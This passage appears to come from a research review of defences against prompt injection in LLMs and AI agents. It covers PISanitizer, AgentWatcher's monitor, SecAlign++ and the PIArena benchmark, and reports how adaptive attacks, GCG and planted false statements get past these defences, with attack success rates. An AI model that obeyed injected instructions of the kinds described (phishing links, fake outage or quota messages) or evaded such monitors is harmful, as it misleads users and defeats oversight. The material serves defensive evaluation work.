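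The argument holds only if an instruction the main LLM obeys also draws high attention during PISanitizer's check. The check uses a different prompt, and often a different LLM. It could, in principle, miss an instruction that takes effect only alongside the user's request.

Geng and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks, including some that told the LLM to stay inactive during the check, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. These attacks were not very strong, since three of the six succeeded only 35% to 40% of the time even with no defence in place. Geng's 2026 work includes harder adaptive tests.

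The dilemma also applies only to attacks that use instructions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer cannot stop false statements like PoisonedRAG's.

PISanitizer also removes harmless instructions, because it cannot distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection against AI agents, it cut the attack success rate from 0.48 to 0.03, but utility without an attack fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 tasks it had disrupted and found that 11 depended on an instruction in the context, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account.

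### AgentWatcher: checking the cause against rules

To separate harmful instructions from useful ones, a defence has to consider what the user asked for. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. The first, a form of traceback, uses attention weights to find the parts of the context that most influenced the agent's action, and keeps up to three passages of about 210 tokens each. A second LLM, the monitor, then reads these passages together with the user's task, the action and a list of rules. One rule counts a request for something beyond the user's task as an injection, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. The monitor gives a verdict with a short explanation, and the system can stop the agent if the monitor detects an injection.

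The AttnTrace experiments had already suggested that a shorter text makes detection easier. When DataSentinel examined only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell from 100% to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the ASR from 22% to at most 1%, while utility without an attack fell only from 73% to 71%. The rules seem to account for most of this result. When Wang and colleagues skipped the traceback and gave the monitor the whole context, the ASR was still at most 1% and utility was 70%. Traceback helped more on some long-context datasets, such as code completion, where it lowered the ASR of a direct injection from 10% to 3%.

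Each check takes 8.2 seconds, which is too slow to run at every step an agent takes. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running system commands or accessing passwords. The operator then has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and the monitor would not check an attack that uses an unlisted action.

The rules can also be wrong. One rule for agents treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice. This prevents false alarms, but it would help an attacker who had taken over Alice's account.

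## How well do defences hold up in Geng's 2026 work?

Geng's interests in 2026 include prompt injection, AI agents, evaluation, and further training that makes LLMs resist attacks without becoming less useful. The main result so far is PIArena, which runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. *PISmith* and *TASO*, which Geng also co-wrote, test defences and model safeguards. PISanitizer, Geng's own defence, is one of eight tested in PIArena, where it did much worse than in the paper that introduced it.

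### Why earlier results are hard to compare

Developers who test a defence usually choose the user's task, the attacker's task and the attack themselves. StruQ and SecAlign, for example, retrain an LLM to ignore instructions in its context, and their developers tested them mainly with one injected task, printing the word "Hacked".

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests with a wider range of injected tasks. One of the attacks was GCG, an automated search that uses an LLM's internals to find wording that makes it follow injected instructions. Against StruQ, GCG's success value was 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.88 on another, where StruQ's developers had reported 0.04. Against SecAlign, it was 0.24 and 0.72, where SecAlign's developers had reported zero. The GCG tests used only 75 examples in all, so these numbers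 are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

The original utility tests had a similar weakness. The developers had an LLM compare their models' answers with those of a much older model, and the protected and unprotected versions won about equally often. Jia and colleagues instead scored the models' answers against correct ones. On the benchmark from Geng's 2023 paper, SecAlign lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.48.

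Testing with fixed attacks is also a problem, because a real attacker can change the text when a defence blocks it. Attention Tracker caught every Combined Attack on the 2023 benchmark. It missed 66% after Jia and colleagues adapted the attack to it, and 96% when they also let the search reword the injected instruction. On their second benchmark, it missed all the adapted attacks.

Geng did not co-write this critique, but all four of Geng's co-authors on the 2023 benchmark did. PIArena therefore comes from much the same group of researchers, and it also argues for testing defences on varied tasks and against adaptive attacks. Its main addition is software that lets other researchers run such tests.

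### What PIArena tests

PIArena has four modules. The benchmark module supplies the tasks, the attack module puts malicious text into the context, the defence module applies a defence, and the evaluator calculates utility and attack success rate. The modules share a standard format, so a researcher can swap in a new defence without changing the rest.

The benchmark contains 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, seven with fairly short contexts and six with long ones. The user's tasks include answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 write an injected task to suit each sample, in equal numbers of four kinds:

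- **Phishing:** the LLM gives the user a link to a malicious website.
- **Content promotion:** it recommends a particular product or company.
- **Access denial:** it falsely tells the user that a subscription has expired or a quota has run out.
- **Infrastructure failure:** it reports a technical fault that has not happened, such as a database timeout.

Four of the eight defences try to let the LLM finish the user's task safely. Three of them, PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor, delete suspicious text. DataFilter uses a specially trained model, while PromptArmor simply asks an LLM to find the injection. The fourth, SecAlign++, is a successor to SecAlign. The other four defences (DataSentinel, PromptGuard, AttentionTracker and PIGuard) are detectors, which block the response if they find an attack.

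The default LLM is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Each defence faces the Combined Attack, a Direct attack that consists of the injected task alone, and a new adaptive attack that adjusts to the defence's responses. The averages over the 13 datasets are as follows:

| Defence | Utility with no attack | ASR, Combined | ASR, Direct | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
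| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |

AttentionTracker's 1% result is not useful in practice because the defence blocked so many clean contexts that only 15% utility remained without an attack. SecAlign++ had the best result among the defences that kept the LLM usable, though it also reduced utility without an attack.

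Some numbers in the paper's text are wrong. The text gives DataFilter's ASR as 52% and 51% under the two fixed attacks, but those are its utility scores. It also gives PromptArmor's ASR under the Direct attack as 56%, which is again the utility score. The ASR in the table is 50%.

The paper also reports that SecAlign++ had an average utility of 45% under the adaptive attack. That average is correct but misleading, because the recorded utility is exactly zero on all six long-context datasets, both for every defence with a utility score and with no defence. The attack succeeded against SecAlign++ only 2% of the time on one of those datasets, so a measurement fault seems more likely than the attack ruining every answer. On the seven shorter datasets, SecAlign++ averaged 83% utility under attack and 77% without it.

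Geng and colleagues tested GCG on one dataset of news summaries. Its ASR was 86% against SecAlign++, higher than the 63% with no defence, but 11% against PISanitizer and 4% against DataFilter. An operator choosing between SecAlign++ and PISanitizer would therefore need to know whether attackers can see the LLM's internals, as GCG requires, or only its responses.

### Why PISanitizer's ASR rose to 86%

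The PISanitizer paper bases its claim of robustness on six adaptive attacks, none of which had an attack success rate above 4%. It tested them on only one dataset, HotpotQA, and one LLM, Llama 3.1 8B. An attack counted as successful only if the response began with the particular false answer the attacker wanted. PIArena uses more varied data, a different LLM, and injected tasks that an LLM can often carry out alongside the user's.

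These differences explain little of the gap. PIArena includes the same long version of HotpotQA, on which PISanitizer's ASR was 0% under the Combined Attack, 2% under the Direct attack and 82% under the adaptive attack. The LLM, injected tasks and scoring were the same for all three attacks.

The attacks differ more. Four of the original six followed a fixed design, and the other two searched for wording that would draw little attention during PISanitizer's check. PIArena's attack repeatedly revises its text based on the protected system's responses, and it succeeds if any attempt works. On one set of questions, it took an average of 1.5 rounds to beat PISanitizer and 4.6 to beat SecAlign++.

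The result also weakens Geng and colleagues' argument that a more compelling instruction is easier to delete. The fixed attacks fit that idea, since the plain Direct attack got past PISanitizer more often than the more forceful Combined Attack. But in a successful adaptive attack, enough of the text survives the check for the main LLM to act on it, and an attacker can evidently find such wording in a few tries.

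### Agents and unprotected models

PISanitizer's results with AI agents were mixed. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 42% to 7%, and utility rose from 52% to 63%. On AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo, the ASR fell from 40% to 7%, but utility also fell, from 56% to 43%. AgentDyn's contexts include helpful instructions from third parties, and PISanitizer tends to delete those too. On WASP, a test for agents that browse the web, the ASR was 38% with PISanitizer and 37% without it. The test was simplified to a single web page for each of 84 cases.

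No other defence did well on all of these tests either. SecAlign++ brought the ASR on AgentDojo to zero, but utility was only 19%. The low utility may be partly due to the underlying LLM, since SecAlign++ has to retrain the model and could not have used GPT-4o, the default for this test.

Geng and colleagues also ran the Direct attack on commercial models with no added defence, using short question-answering tasks. The ASR was 92% for GPT-4o, 83% for Gemini 3 Pro, 70% for GPT-5 and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But prompt injection is still unsolved, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also concludes. The strongest attacker in that paper was the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

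GPT-5 followed the injected instructions 70% of the time in PIArena, but only 1% of the time in the PISanitizer paper's test of the Combined Attack on HotpotQA. Much of the difference is probably due to the injected tasks. GPT-5 also completed 81% of the users' tasks in PIArena, so in at least half of the cases it did what both the user and the attacker wanted. A user who gets a correct answer with a phishing link attached may not notice anything wrong.

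### False statements without instructions

Most of these defences look for instructions or train the LLM to ignore them, so a planted false statement can get through. The LLM can then give the attacker's answer while doing what the user asked.

Geng and colleagues tested defences against PoisonedRAG's false passages on the Natural Questions dataset. The attack success rate was 81% with no defence. DataFilter, PromptArmor and PIGuard made almost no difference, leaving it between 78% and 82%. It fell to 74% with PromptGuard, 67% with PISanitizer, 58% with SecAlign++ and 44% with DataSentinel. AttentionTracker reduced it to 1%, but its utility on this dataset was zero even without an attack.

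To stop such an attack reliably, a defence would have to identify which statements are true, or at least which sources to trust. Geng and colleagues suggest checking the context against trusted outside sources. Their results show that defences against injected instructions give little protection from disinformation. They did not test defences built for this problem, such as the RevPRAG detector from Tan and colleagues, so the results do not show that every defence fails.

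### What the 2023 benchmark no longer measures

All of the same defences except PromptArmor do very well on the 2023 benchmark that Geng co-wrote. The attack success rate is 44% with no defence, 31% with PromptArmor, 7% with DataFilter, 4% with PISanitizer, 1% with SecAlign++ and zero with each of the four detectors.

The benchmark is therefore now too easy for a low ASR to be good evidence of a strong defence, though it can still expose a weak one. Its attacks are fixed and public, and developers have had years to study them. PromptGuard had an ASR of zero on the benchmark but let through 92% of PIArena's adaptive attacks. Even the zero may mean little, because Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard wrongly flagged 89% of the benchmark's clean data.

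### How reliable are PIArena's figures?

By default, the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is the target, writes the malicious text and judges whether the attack worked. Its size probably matters least in its role as the target, because without a defence the Direct attack succeeded about as often on models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters. But the averages for the eight defences all come from the small model, and a stronger attacker might do better against those defences.

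*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller effect from adaptive attacks, using the same Qwen model as an agent. Averaged across defences, the ASR was 21.7% for the most successful fixed attack on each defence and 41.8% for the most successful adaptive one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. This supports PIArena's finding that fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are, but suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack and the task.

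The judge's accuracy is a more serious concern. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found 98% correct. That is accurate enough for a single attempt, but the adaptive attack makes up to about 100 attempts per sample and stops as soon as the judge accepts one.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, had a stronger LLM recheck the successes. It rejected 11 of 400 on an unprotected model, but 36 of 69 with Penman's own defence in place. Most of the rejected responses did not mention the injected task. In a second, longer run, the PIArena judge wrongly accepted 81 of 36,318 responses, or about 1 in 450. If such errors were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success about 20% of the time.

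This error mainly affects the results for strong defences, because the attack runs for longer against them. SecAlign++'s 21% could therefore be considerably too high. PISanitizer's 86% is probably more accurate, since the attack usually beat it quickly. Penman has an interest in the result, as the developer of a competing defence, and did not check whether the judge had also missed real successes.

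Penman also disputes the loss of utility that Geng and colleagues reported for SecAlign++. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B showed no such loss on PIArena's questions, where it kept 79% utility. It did lose utility on a different benchmark, scoring 79% compared with 91% for the unprotected model.

The adaptive attack assumes that the attacker can query the defence repeatedly. Someone who plants text on a web page usually cannot see how a stranger's assistant responds to it, but if the assistant is a public product, they can open an account and test the attack there. The assumption is therefore reasonable for widely available systems and less so for a company's private one.

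A low ASR under any single adaptive attack is also weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) presents another defence and describes an attempt to test it with PISmith. In most configurations the attack never had a first success to learn from, and the paper does not count those runs as evidence of robustness.

PIArena's injected tasks are also artificial, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they may not fully reflect real attacks. All four kinds concern what the LLM tells the user. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) list other ways attacks differ, such as whether they alter an agent's memory or wait for a condition before taking effect. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of this range, which makes it hard to compare one defence's low ASR with another's.

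Defences have done no better in more realistic tests. *MetaPI* (2026) builds attacks from ordinary agent benchmarks and tests eight defences, including PromptArmor, DataSentinel and a version of SecAlign. None combined high utility with strong security under adaptive attack.

Some newer defences resist PIArena's adaptive attack. Penman's defence marks untrusted text inside the LLM's internal calculations, where an attacker's words cannot remove the mark. The attack succeeded on 11% of samples after the recheck, compared with 97% for the same model without protection. Penman also cites a defence called WARD, whose developers report attack success rates of 1% to 6%. But when Penman gave GCG access to the protected model's internals, GCG succeeded on 36 of 50 samples from another benchmark. Further training against attacks reduced this to 7 of 50.
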